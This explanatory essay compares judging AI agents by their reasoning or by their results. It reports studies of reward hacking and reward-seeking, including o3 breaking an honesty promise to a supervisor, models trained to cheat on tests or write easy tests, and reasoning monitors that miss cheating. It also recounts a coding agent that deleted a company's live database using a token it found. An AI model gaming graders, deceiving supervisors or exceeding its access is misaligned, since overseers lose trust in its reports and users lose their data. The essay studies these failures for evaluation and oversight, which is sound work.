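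Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that when an agent reaches a correct answer through unsound reasoning, its reliability on new problems is unknown. This is a weaker claim than saying its reliability is low, and their main results don't compare how agents did on later problems after sound and unsound successes. Agents ignored evidence most often, in 82% of runs, on the procedural tasks, where the best of them came close to full marks when given enough guidance. They ignored it in 60% of runs on the hypothesis tasks, which they found much harder. An agent following a known procedure can often skip a reading without harm, so ignoring evidence may be a warning sign only in some kinds of work.

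Other results from the study are more directly relevant to forecasting. The researchers gave each model 20 to 25 reasoning questions per environment to estimate its reasoning ability there. Differences in this ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation in task success that their statistical model explained, compared with 1.5% for the choice of scaffold. Reasoning ability therefore seems to matter a great deal, but the evidence comes from only three models, and the researchers measured this ability by checking whether answers were right, not by reading the agents' reasons.

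They then tested whether an agent would do better if it started from good reasoning in another run. They ran each task 15 times and saved the runs. In new attempts, they put part of a saved run into the agent's history and replayed its tool calls, so the agent continued from that point. On procedural tasks, one or two steps from a successful run were enough to improve on the agent's usual results, while steps from a failed run had little effect. In two of the hypothesis domains, and in planning how to synthesise a molecule, agents improved only when they received all but the last step or two of a successful run, by which time most of the work was done.

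In those two hypothesis domains, identifying ions and working out a molecule's structure, agents had a less than 5% chance of succeeding in every one of four to six attempts. One success there is weak evidence that an agent will succeed again, even on the same task. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, so newer models may handle evidence better.

### Where the right answer came from

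An agent can also succeed because it came across the answer during the test, as the coding agents did when they found the maintainers' later fix. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, measured how much a score can depend on this. They gave three small open-weight models 135 questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia. Each model answered every question under three conditions: with only the material the benchmark allows, with an added source that stated the right answer, and with the same added source changed to state a wrong answer of the same type and roughly the same length.

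| Model | No answer supplied | Right answer supplied | Wrong answer supplied | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% | 25.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% | 23.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% | 19.1 points |

The wrong answers were included because an extra source could have helped simply by giving the model more to read. In that case, a source with a wrong answer should have helped too, but every model did worse with one than with no extra source. For example, when asked who wrote the screenplay for Alain Resnais's second film, the model answered incorrectly without an extra source and correctly when a source named Alain Robbe-Grillet. When the source gave a different name, the model repeated it.

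A score can't reveal this dependence. A tester who saw only that Qwen2.5-32B had scored 83.3% couldn't know that it would score 11.3 points lower without the supplied answers. The leak also hid a difference between models. The larger Qwen model beat the smaller one by 5.0 points when neither had the answers, but trailed it by 0.6 points when both did. The 0.6-point gap is too small to show that the smaller model was better, but a buyer who saw only the scores with answers would have had no reason to prefer the larger one.

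Searching the log for copied answers worked only for the simplest kind of leak. Luo and Peng used a program that looked for a single source containing both the words of the question and the model's answer. Given one run that had relied on a supplied answer and one that had succeeded without doing so, it ranked the first as more suspicious at least 92% of the time. When they split the answer across two sources that the model had to combine, the program ranked the runs correctly only 38% of the time for Llama and 14% for Qwen2.5-32B. Yet the two models still did 11.8 and 14.6 points better, respectively, when the supplied answer was right than when it was wrong.

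Because Luo and Peng planted the answers, their results don't show how often agents find answers in ordinary tests. Looking up an answer is also not always a fault. The higher score may better predict how a company's research assistant will perform if its sources will state the answer plainly, but the lower score is the better predictor if nobody has written the answer down yet.

### What an agent's route adds to the forecast

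Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, examined whether an agent's choice of tools helps predict whether it succeeds. In the data, 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times. Lee focused on cases where the same model both succeeded and failed at the same task, so neither the model's ability nor the task's difficulty could explain the difference. The successful runs stayed slightly closer to the set of tools that most of the successful runs by other model families had used.

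The difference was not detectable in the first half of a run. Lee estimates that a monitor that checked each run three-quarters of the way through and restarted the third of runs that had strayed furthest would raise the success rate of those runs by 8.8 percentage points. Lee argues that straying causes the failures, but an agent might instead turn to unusual tools because the usual ones have already failed. The monitor would be useful to a company in either case. The log helps predict whether the current run will succeed, but this is not yet evidence about the agent's next task.

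An unusual route to a solution can also be a sound one. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) classed 10.7% of 1,136 coding runs that had passed their tests as "Lucky Passes", reached through a poor process such as blind retries or never checking the fix. The share ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. But 12.3% of the Lucky Passes were valid solutions by a different approach, and another 33.6% were partial fixes that passed because the tests were incomplete. Better tests would have caught the partial fixes without anyone judging the process. Sahoo and colleagues suspect that agents that rely on trial and error will be unpredictable when tests are expensive or actions are irreversible. That seems likely, but they did not study the agents under those conditions.

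Testers can also improve forecasts without reading the agent's reasoning. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated tasks on 18 scales, including how much logical reasoning a task demands and how unusual it is. They then used a model's results to estimate the level it could handle on each scale. A model that can handle logical reasoning up to level 2 will probably fail a task that demands level 4, whatever its average score. In tests of 15 models, forecasts based on these ratings were better than forecasts from the other statistical methods tested, especially on new kinds of task.

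*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) compares this to knowing that a high jumper can clear two metres, which is more useful than knowing that the jumper has succeeded in 85% of all attempts. Ratings like these could expose Agent B, whose results would get worse as tasks became less familiar, but only if the testers included some unfamiliar tasks.

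### Outcome bias

People tend to give too much weight to a single result, even when they know everything relevant about the decision behind it. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate the thinking behind 15 medical decisions, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it.

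Each student rated two versions of this case, with other cases in between. The doctor had the same information in both, so the decision was equally good, but the average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should count. Seven said it should not, but their ratings showed the same bias. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people.

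The bias also affected forecasts in a later experiment, where students predicted how competent each doctor would be in the future on a scale from 0 to 100. Baron and Hershey told them that other staff performed the operations and that the doctor had known nothing the students didn't. Doctors whose patients did well got ratings 3.4 points higher on average than those whose patients did badly, even though the analysis left out students who thought the outcome should matter.

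In another experiment, 111 students said whether they would let a fellow student choose gambles for them. In one version, the fellow student drew a card from a deck with an unknown mix of red and black, then switched to an ordinary deck for the second draw. Red won $20 and black won nothing. Drawing red gave some reason to stay with the unknown deck and drawing black gave reason to leave it, so the student who lost and switched had chosen better than the one who won and switched. But 13 of 29 people became more willing to let the winner choose for them, and one became less willing. For the loser, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

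A manager who has read a refund agent's reasons and found them bad could make the same mistake when the customer turns out to deserve the money. But this doesn't discredit judging agents by long records of results. Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are good evidence when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, or can learn the odds from a series of similar decisions. Each card drawn from the unknown deck is evidence about the cards left in it, and each result gives a shop similar evidence about a new agent it is testing.

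### When a shortcut is simply a good method

Suppose a refund agent pays whenever an order appears on the first page of the customer's account, instead of counting the days since delivery. That page shows only parcels delivered in the last 30 days, so the agent is nearly always right, and it is quicker than one that does the arithmetic. A reliabilist, who judges a method by how often it gives the right result, would call this a good method for as long as the page stays the same. The shop would gain nothing by replacing the agent with a more principled one that made more mistakes.

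How similar the future tasks are to the tested ones therefore matters most. If a share q of the tasks in service are new and the rest resemble the test, Agent B's success rate is

$$0.925 - 0.375q$$

This equals Agent A's 90% when q is 1/15, or about 7%. Below that, Agent B is the better choice despite its shortcut. At a shop with a fixed policy and steady customers, q might stay below that level for months, then rise above it in a day if the shop redesigns its account page to show 60 days of orders. The problem would appear in the outcomes only after the agent had started paying late claims. Someone who knew about the shortcut could have predicted the problem before the redesign.

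An agent's success on new cases also depends on whether something catches its mistakes as it works. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), coding agents reasoned without noticing their mistakes in 76% of cases, but they still solved 72% of their tasks because failing tests and error messages exposed the mistakes. Agents that operate a computer's ordinary programs usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of their tasks, since they got less feedback on whether a correction had worked. If the shop's payment tool rejects any order delivered more than 30 days ago, bad reasoning about dates will do much less damage.

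When an agent's method matters, a reader still has to be able to identify it. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on questions from a graduate economics exam, with and without a misleading passage. The passage lowered the share of right answers from 62.2% to 49.1%, but the explanations were just as orderly. A reader who forecast accuracy from how well the explanations read would have missed the decline.

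Unsound reasoning is a greater risk when the agent keeps notes for later use. *SEAR* (2026) studied robot-controlling agents that save lessons from their own experience. A useful skill in the saved library raised success on later tasks, but agents also passed on wrong beliefs. If the refund agent pays one valid claim because the customer is "loyal" and records that as a rule, it can go on to make a series of improper payments.

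## What happens when agents are trained on the measure

Suppose a shop's logs show that its refund agent opens the order record in 60% of cases. The agent decides correctly in 95% of those cases and in 70% of the rest, or 85% overall. A manager who approves only the decisions in which the agent opened the record is right to trust them. The shop then retrains the agent, rewarding it for opening the record, and soon it opens the record every time. If its decisions don't change, 85% of them are still correct, but all of them now pass the manager's check.

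The check worked because an agent that opened the record usually went on to use it, but the training rewarded only opening it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The training might still have improved the decisions, if opening the record more often led the agent to use it more. To find out, the shop needs a second measure that it kept out of the training.

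Training also exposes faults in a measure that ordinary testing would miss. Someone who tests an agent 100 times sees only the loopholes it uses in those runs. A model in training makes far more attempts, and whenever a loophole earns a high score, the model becomes more likely to use it again. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training games with built-in loopholes, including one game in which models evaluated themselves. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

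### From step labels to final answers

In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared outcome supervision with process supervision on school maths problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong, and how often a solution with the right answer contained a mistake in its reasoning. Outcome supervision produced about as many right answers as process supervision and needed less labelling. But to get the reasoning right too, they needed feedback on the steps, or a reward model (a model that learns to score solutions) that imitated such feedback. Their best results cut final-answer errors from 16.8% to 12.7%, and reasoning errors among solutions with the right answer from 14.0% to 3.4%.

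In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used harder problems, taken from mathematics competitions. They trained one reward model on final answers and another on about 800,000 human labels for individual steps. A language model wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. On a subset of the test problems, the reward model trained on step labels picked a correct solution 78% of the time, compared with 72% for the one trained on final answers.

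This tested step scores as a check on finished work. Picking the top-scoring solution from 1,860 does test the scores somewhat, because a wrong solution with a high enough score will be picked, and the step scores performed well. But Lightman and colleagues did not then use the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their result doesn't show what happens when a model learns to get high step scores.

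The Chinese company DeepSeek tried rewarding individual reasoning steps while developing R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, but abandoned the approach. It reported that steps were hard to define outside narrow tasks and hard to check for correctness, and that using a reward model for steps led to reward hacking. DeepSeek instead rewarded the right format and correct final answers, which simple rules or software tests could check.

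Researchers call this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) notes that standard versions typically reward correctness and format, but not how well a reader can monitor the reasoning. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) identifies RLVR as the main driver of recent advances in reasoning models.

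Step rewards still appeal to people who train agents, because one verdict after a hundred tool calls doesn't show which calls helped. AgentPRM, which Sanjiban Choudhury published in 2025, estimates how promising a step is from how well the agent does when it continues from there. Such a reward is a forecast of the outcome, so it would reinforce the refund agent's invented "loyal customer" rule as long as the rule led to correct refunds. To reward sound steps, developers need someone or something that can judge them, and steps in a negotiation are harder to judge than steps in algebra. In 2026, outcome rewards remain the standard, and step rewards mostly supplement them.

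### Models that work for the grader

A model trained on outcomes may learn to do whatever its grader rewards, instead of what its developers or users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because such a model behaves just like a well-meaning one whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

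To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, according to which the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. They then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and calculated

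$$\text{gap} = P(\text{style A} \mid \text{grader wants A, users want B}) - P(\text{style A} \mid \text{grader wants B, users want A})$$

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks, so neither was more correct.

The documents had to give the two parties opposing preferences because models otherwise assumed that everybody agreed. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law favoured a certain style and concluded that the leadership must favour it too. Højmark and colleagues also kept the preferences out of the prompt, since a capable model might recognise the test and choose whatever it thought the testers wanted. To validate the method, they trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On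 short Python tasks, the method identified whom each model had learned to please.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run meant to improve its capabilities, which included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader, while the balance between the other parties changed much less. This suggests the later versions were not simply more easily swayed by documents of any kind.

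In another test, the model could complete a task only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor. In the documents, OpenAI's leadership always wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
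| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned from the documents. Documents describing a grader that rewarded completing the task therefore changed little, while those describing a grader that rewarded honesty made the model keep its promise nine times out of ten. A tester who saw only the second result might have called the model honest, but its honesty depended on what it had learned the grader would reward.

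Reading the reasoning would have exposed some of this behaviour. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but took a final action aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model took such an action without reasoning about the grader.

These results come from unfinished versions of one model, on tasks where reward-seeking was especially likely. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect, so outcome training doesn't always produce measurable reward-seeking. Rewarding a model for cheating on tests does seem to strengthen reward-seeking. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by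 an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) discusses a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But a model that had learned only that graders penalise cheating might cheat again wherever it expected no grader.

### Why varied training may make this worse

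If a refund agent has learned a shortcut that depends on one layout of the account page, the usual remedy is to train it on many layouts. But more varied training may not remove reward-seeking, because working out what the grader rewards can be useful in every environment. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during training. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

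An earlier and simpler model, in *Physics of RL*, shows how this could happen. Let p be the share of attempts in which the model reasons about how to get a reward, s its average reward in those attempts, and l its average reward in the others. Its overall average is then

$$\text{average reward} = p\,s + (1-p)\,l$$

If attempts that involve reward-seeking succeed more often than the rest, the average success rate rises with their share, so training makes reward-seeking more common. Suppose the refund agent thinks about its grader in 1% of attempts and succeeds in 70% of those, compared with 50% of the rest. Training favours attempts of the first kind, but it also improves the agent's ordinary skill at refunds. If the success rate of the other attempts quickly reaches 70%, reward-seeking loses its advantage while it is still rare.

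Now suppose the agent trains on refunds and hundreds of other tasks. Getting better at refunds doesn't help it much with debugging. But if the habit of thinking about the grader carries over between tasks, training on each task strengthens it for all of them. If the total amount of computing is fixed, the agent also gets less practice at each task, so its ordinary skills improve more slowly. In the model, even a very rare habit can become dominant if the training is varied enough, though a habit that is rarer at the start requires more variety.

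The conclusion assumes that reward-seeking helps on average and that it carries over to other tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. Thinking about the grader might be of little use to an agent that can't yet do the task. Some ordinary skills, such as arithmetic, also carry over well, so varied training should strengthen those too. *Physics of RL* warns against taking the details of its model too seriously, and proposes experiments on small models to measure how much reward-seeking helps and how well it carries over. The prediction is a reason to check for reward-seeking as training becomes more varied, but not a good reason to train on fewer kinds of task, since that would bring back the narrow shortcuts.

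### Approving each step in advance

Rewarding the stated reasoning can make the text look right without changing what the agent does. Another approach is to reward each proposed action for how good it seems beforehand, and never for what happens later. This is the training method behind Karnofsky's proposal that a person judge an AI's steps before it carries them out. In 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed it as myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, or MONA.

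In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action at step t gets credit for the rewards that follow it, usually with less weight on the more distant ones:

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here r is the reward at each step and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. MONA removes the later rewards and adds the overseer's approval, a:

$$r_t + a_t$$

The optimisation is myopic because the agent learns nothing from the later results of its action, but the overseer considers where the action is likely to lead, so the approval is non-myopic.

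Farquhar and colleagues tried this on a coding task in which the model first wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and the reward depended on whether the program passed those tests. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were too easy, because its program was then more likely to pass. Under MONA, the reward for writing the tests came only from the overseer's approval, so the model gained nothing by making them easy.

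Similarly, suppose an agent handling refunds writes to a customer before deciding her claim, and its developers reward it if she doesn't complain within a week. Ordinary training could teach it to write messages that discourage complaints. Under MONA, an overseer would judge each message before the agent sent it, and the agent would get no reward for the customer's later silence. MONA removes only the incentive to use one step to set up a reward at a later one, so the agent could still exploit an overseer's mistake about a single message.

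In 2023, Byrnes agreed that Karnofsky's version would remove this incentive but expected it to make advanced AI much less capable. Suppose an AI designing an aircraft proposes to email a bolt supplier and ask what temperature it uses to temper its steel. That could be an excellent question, but an overseer would need to know a great deal about the design to see why. The AI gets no reward if the project succeeds, so it has a reason to choose this question only if the overseer prefers it to thousands of similar but useless ones.

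The same problem affects any good action that people don't understand. Byrnes gave the example of move 37, a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo. Expert players said their teachers would have punished AlphaGo's style of play. A program rewarded only for moves that experts approved in advance would have had no incentive to play that way. Byrnes also thought that an AI trained on approval could still develop long-term aims of its own, because predicting what an overseer will approve involves thinking about the future.

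How much capability an agent loses under MONA depends on the job. Byrnes allowed that the AI of 2023, which was poor at working things out for itself, might lose nothing or even gain. An overseer can understand a refund claim in a minute, so a shop would lose little by requiring approval in advance. The loss would be much greater for an agent that had spent a week on an aircraft design, because the overseer might have to repeat much of its work. Overseers could learn from how earlier projects turned out, but if they approved whatever had produced good results before, the agent would again be learning indirectly from outcomes.

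### Training that makes reasoning easier to monitor

Outcome training can also improve monitorability. Xiong and colleagues trained two small models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on maths, code, science and instruction-following tasks, separately and together. They rewarded only correct answers and format, not monitorability, which they then measured mostly with hint tests, using Guan and colleagues' score, which has a maximum of 1. The table shows both models' average gains on some of the tests.

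| Training tasks | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement came early, and it depended on the training tasks. Training on science alone made the larger model harder to monitor on code. The early gains may be overstated, because each compares the starting model with the best version saved during that phase, and some versions would score higher by chance.

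Instruction-following tasks, which require an answer to meet stated constraints, were especially useful. When Xiong and colleagues trained the larger model on only the other three kinds of task, its peak score was 0.542. With a second stage of training on instruction following, the peak was 0.639. The two-stage version also trained for 1,200 steps instead of 800, so the type of task may not explain the whole difference. Very hard tasks produced almost no gain, and allowing longer answers during training could reduce the gain even when it improved performance.

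Models that got better at the tasks didn't reliably become easier to monitor. Xiong and colleagues link the gains in monitorability mainly to more predictable responses and closer attention to the prompt, not to answers that depended more on the written reasoning. A model that pays more attention to the prompt might mention a hint more often, which would help a monitor even if the rest of the reasoning had little effect on the answer.

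Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, instead reward a model for writing reasoning that is informative about its output. For each prompt, the model writes several pieces of reasoning, each followed by an output. The reward compares how likely an output is after its own reasoning with how likely it is, on average, after all the pieces:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{1}{L}\,\log\frac{P_{\text{own}}}{P_{\text{average}}}$$

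Here the two P's are the probabilities that the model assigns to the output in each case, and L is the output's length. Suppose the refund agent refuses a claim, and a refusal is 90% likely after the reasoning it wrote but 45% likely on average after the reasoning from each of its attempts. The logarithm is then log 2, or about 0.69. If the agent writes the same vague paragraph before every decision, the logarithm is zero.

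The training concentrates on the least informative reasoning. It also keeps the model's output after a given piece of reasoning close to what the original model would have produced. Otherwise, the model could develop a private code in which harmless words predicted a refusal. The training doesn't use a monitor's verdicts, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular monitor.

Anwar and colleagues first tested whether the method could repair reasoning that had become less informative. They trained gpt-oss-120b to reason more briefly, which lowered the average monitorability score a model judge gave it on hard science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Their method recovered 56% of the loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition maths, which wasn't part of this training, it recovered 24% of the loss.

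They also tried it on a small coding model whose reasoning rarely revealed when it had passed the visible tests without solving the task. A monitor reading that reasoning caught 1.4% of these cases before the extra training and 37.4% afterwards, so it still missed more than 60%. Its false positive rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding longer reasoning instead raised the share caught to just 3.9%, so length explains little of the improvement.

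The reward does not directly test whether the reasons are true. If the refund agent refuses a claim because of the customer's surname but writes that the parcel arrived too late, its reasoning still predicts the refusal and can earn a high reward. Anwar and colleagues report that the gains came with more faithful reasoning, but a developer would still need hint tests to check for hidden influences like this.

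Koller is less optimistic about the most advanced models. During RLVR, models sometimes drift into strange or apparently meaningless language in their chains of thought. Koller proved that this training allows unlimited drift, whereas training a model to imitate examples does not. In experiments, the drift appeared when a model was learning to solve problems that its starting model couldn't. Koller also proved that developers can't limit the drift without limiting the expected reward, which suggests that they can't make models easier to monitor during such training without losing some performance.

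These findings are compatible because they concern different conditions. Xiong and colleagues studied small models and found the best results on tasks of moderate difficulty. Anwar and colleagues added a separate stage after the main training, and performance on the general-knowledge and competition maths tests stayed the same or improved. Neither result shows that a developer could keep reasoning readable without a trade-off while teaching a model to solve problems it could not solve before.

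## How the choice changes workflows and human oversight

A shop that buys an agent usually has no say in how the developer trained it, but it does decide what the agent may do without asking, what the system records, and when a person reviews the agent's work. These decisions depend on whether the shop judges the agent by its stated reasoning or its results.

### Two ways to run refunds

In a fixed-step workflow, the shop writes the procedure. The agent opens the order record, finds the delivery date, counts the days, applies the 30-day rule and writes a short reason for its decision. An employee then reads the reason, and the payment tool releases money only if the employee approves.

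In a goal-based workflow, the shop tells the agent to refund every customer who qualifies under the policy, and nobody else. The shop limits what the agent may do but lets it decide how to reach the goal. A program checks the results, and employees deal with the problems it finds.

| | Fixed steps | Goal and limits |
|---|---|---|
| **What the system must log** | The reason and evidence the reviewer saw, the exact payment proposed, who approved it and what the tool then paid | Every tool call and message, the database before and after, the version of the model and its instructions, and later complaints and bank disputes |
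| **Where people sit** | Between each decision and its payment | Before launch, writing the goal, limits and tests; after payment, handling failures |
| **What people read** | Every reason, beside the order record | Failed checks, appeals and a random sample of transcripts |

When the steps are fixed, the log has to preserve what the reviewer saw. Otherwise nobody can tell later whether a bad approval was the reviewer's mistake or the result of missing information. Any evidence the organization requires should also be checkable against the log, as in the rule that Chatrath and colleagues proposed.

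In the goal-based workflow, limits replace some of the human review, so the payment tool should enforce them instead of relying on the agent to follow them. They also have to cover multiple payments together. The Next Web's *Why businesses need clearer limits before AI agents are authorized to act* describes an agent that may refund up to $50 without review and a user who asks for ten $50 refunds instead of one for $500. A limit on each customer's monthly refund total would stop this.

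The two workflows also tend to miss different errors. The fixed-step workflow misses the courier's false date, while the goal-based one misses valid claims paid under the invented "loyal customer" rule.

### Mollick's case for defining good output

In July 2025, Ethan Mollick made a business case for goal-based work in One Useful Thing's *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can*. The essay begins with research by Ruthanne Huising on teams that mapped how their own companies worked. The teams found outputs that nobody used, duplicated effort and semi-official ways of getting things done. One CEO put his head on the table after a manager walked him through the map.

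Companies often spend months on such maps before they automate anything, and Mollick suggested that they may soon be able to skip them. His argument relies on the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general AI methods with enough computing power have tended to beat systems built on human expertise. AlphaZero, for example, learned chess by playing against itself, without the opening theory programmed into earlier machines. Similarly, a company could define a good sales report, train an agent to produce one and let the agent work out how to do it.

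Mollick compared two agents, Manus and ChatGPT agent, to illustrate this. Manus's makers built it by hand on top of Claude, with hundreds of lines of instructions, including how to write a to-do list. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent on final outcomes, rewarding good results however it reached them. Mollick asked both for a graph comparing the ratings of the best human and computer chess players over time, and both produced one. But ChatGPT agent found more credible sources for one disputed rating, while Manus relied on a basic search that led back to a speculative Reddit discussion. When Mollick asked for the graph as a working Excel file, ChatGPT agent's file worked and Manus's had errors.

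The comparison covered only one task, and the agents ran on different companies' models, so it can't show that outcome training caused the difference. Mollick said ChatGPT agent was likely to improve faster, because improving it took more chips and examples while improving Manus took more work by hand, but he didn't claim to know which agent was better. He also looked at more than the output, since he had to check where each agent had found a rating to learn that one came from a weaker source.

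Several readers replied that processes which look pointless often have a purpose that nobody wrote down. One, a consultant to non-profit organisations, gave the example of a meeting that produces nothing but keeps a team together. Another cited Chesterton's fence, the principle that nobody should remove a fence until they know why it was built. A third, in the comments at One Useful Thing, bet that most strange complexity has a good reason behind it.

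A step in a refund process could easily serve a purpose besides deciding refunds. Suppose a clerk used to phone every customer who reported a damaged item. The calls add nothing to the refund decision, so an agent that the shop judges on correct refunds would drop them. But the shop may have learned from those calls that one courier was crushing parcels.

The blog post *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, a reply from August 2025, doubts that most organisations can define good output. Winning at chess is easy to define, but companies argue about their goals, and employees learn to game the measures. The post also disputes the chess example. Stockfish, which it calls the top program since 2020, combines a small trained network with a human-designed search program, and it beat a rival that learned almost entirely by playing itself.

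Companies have already had trouble choosing a measure. In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in how the payments company organised customer service, and that quality had fallen as a result (Fortune, 2025). Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe*, summarising a CNBC report, describes a customer-service agent that granted unauthorised refunds to win positive reviews. Both companies would have benefited from a better measure. Neither case shows that mapping the old process would have supplied one, but someone who had asked why that process existed would have been more likely to notice what the measure left out.

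### What companies have done since

At first, most companies kept control of the steps their agents took. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed people building agents and analysed 86 systems in use or on trial. Of these, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the agent's work. In interviews, teams said they had deliberately given up capability for control.

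Some of their findings support Mollick, though. Teams had fitted their instructions and tests so closely to one model that a newer model could break the workflow, so some kept old models running. A company that specifies only the result has less to rewrite when the model changes. The data come from April to November 2025, and the researchers found many respondents through their own networks, so the percentages are a rough guide to practice at that time.

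Programmers have moved from approving each of an agent's actions in advance to stepping in when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. The agent's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

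In August 2026, Anthropic made this way of working the default for most Claude Code subscribers. An automated check reviews each action, allows safe ones and blocks risky ones. Insight Partners' *The jagged frontier of generative AI* (2026), a summary of an interview with Mollick, likewise describes the bitter lesson as arriving in business.

None of this evidence compares companies that mapped their processes with companies that didn't, and the best of it comes from programming, where a failed test can reveal a mistake within minutes. A shop that learns about bad refunds from its bank two months later has less reason to copy programmers' methods.

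### What each kind of check costs

Suppose the shop handles 10,000 refunds a month, gets 2% of them wrong and loses $80 on each mistake. Without checks, the 200 mistakes cost it $16,000 a month. It could pay people $2 per refund to read the agent's reason before payment, and they might catch 60% of the mistakes. Or a program could compare each payment with the order and delivery records afterwards, at $0.05 per refund. Suppose the program finds 90% of the mistakes, and the shop recovers the money in 70% of those.

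| | Read every reason before payment | Check the state after payment |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking | $20,000 | $500 |
| Mistakes found | 120 | 180 |
| Mistakes prevented or reversed | 120 | 126 |
| Money saved | $9,600 | $10,080 |
| **Net result** | **−$10,400** | **+$9,580** |
| **Net result if each mistake costs $5,000 and is irreversible** | **+$580,000** | **−$500** |

Reading every reason costs more than all the mistakes combined. But if each mistake costs $5,000 and the shop can't recover the money, reading the reasons saves $600,000, while the later check only records the losses.

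The general formula is

$$\text{net result} = N\,(e\,d\,r\,L - c)$$

where N is the number of refunds, e the share that are wrong, d the share of mistakes that the check finds, r the share of those that the shop can still prevent or reverse, L the loss from each mistake and c the cost of checking one refund. For a review before payment, r is 1.

The ranking reverses because the losses are irreversible; their size alone would not reverse it. If the shop could still recover 70% of the $5,000 mistakes it found, the later check would gain $629,500, more than reading would. With these detection rates, reading can gain more only if the shop recovers less than two-thirds (0.6/0.9) of what the later check finds. Below that rate, the better choice also depends on the size of the loss. At 50% recovery, reading is better once a mistake costs more than $650.

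Agents make some mistakes that are hard to undo. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, that ran into a login problem during a routine task. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. This wiped the company's live database and its backups, and thirty hours later the founder was still working to restore service. A state check would have reported the loss at once, but only after it had happened, as in the row of the shop table that ends in −$500. Limiting what the token could do, or requiring a person to approve deletions, might have prevented the loss.

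The cost also depends on how soon the shop can see the outcome, because an agent can repeat a mistake until somebody notices. If a new fault made 2% of refunds wrong, a nightly check could reveal it after about seven bad payments. If the shop had to wait two months for bank disputes, it would make about 400 bad payments first, costing $32,000. The outcome of a ten-year lease comes too late for any check on it to help.

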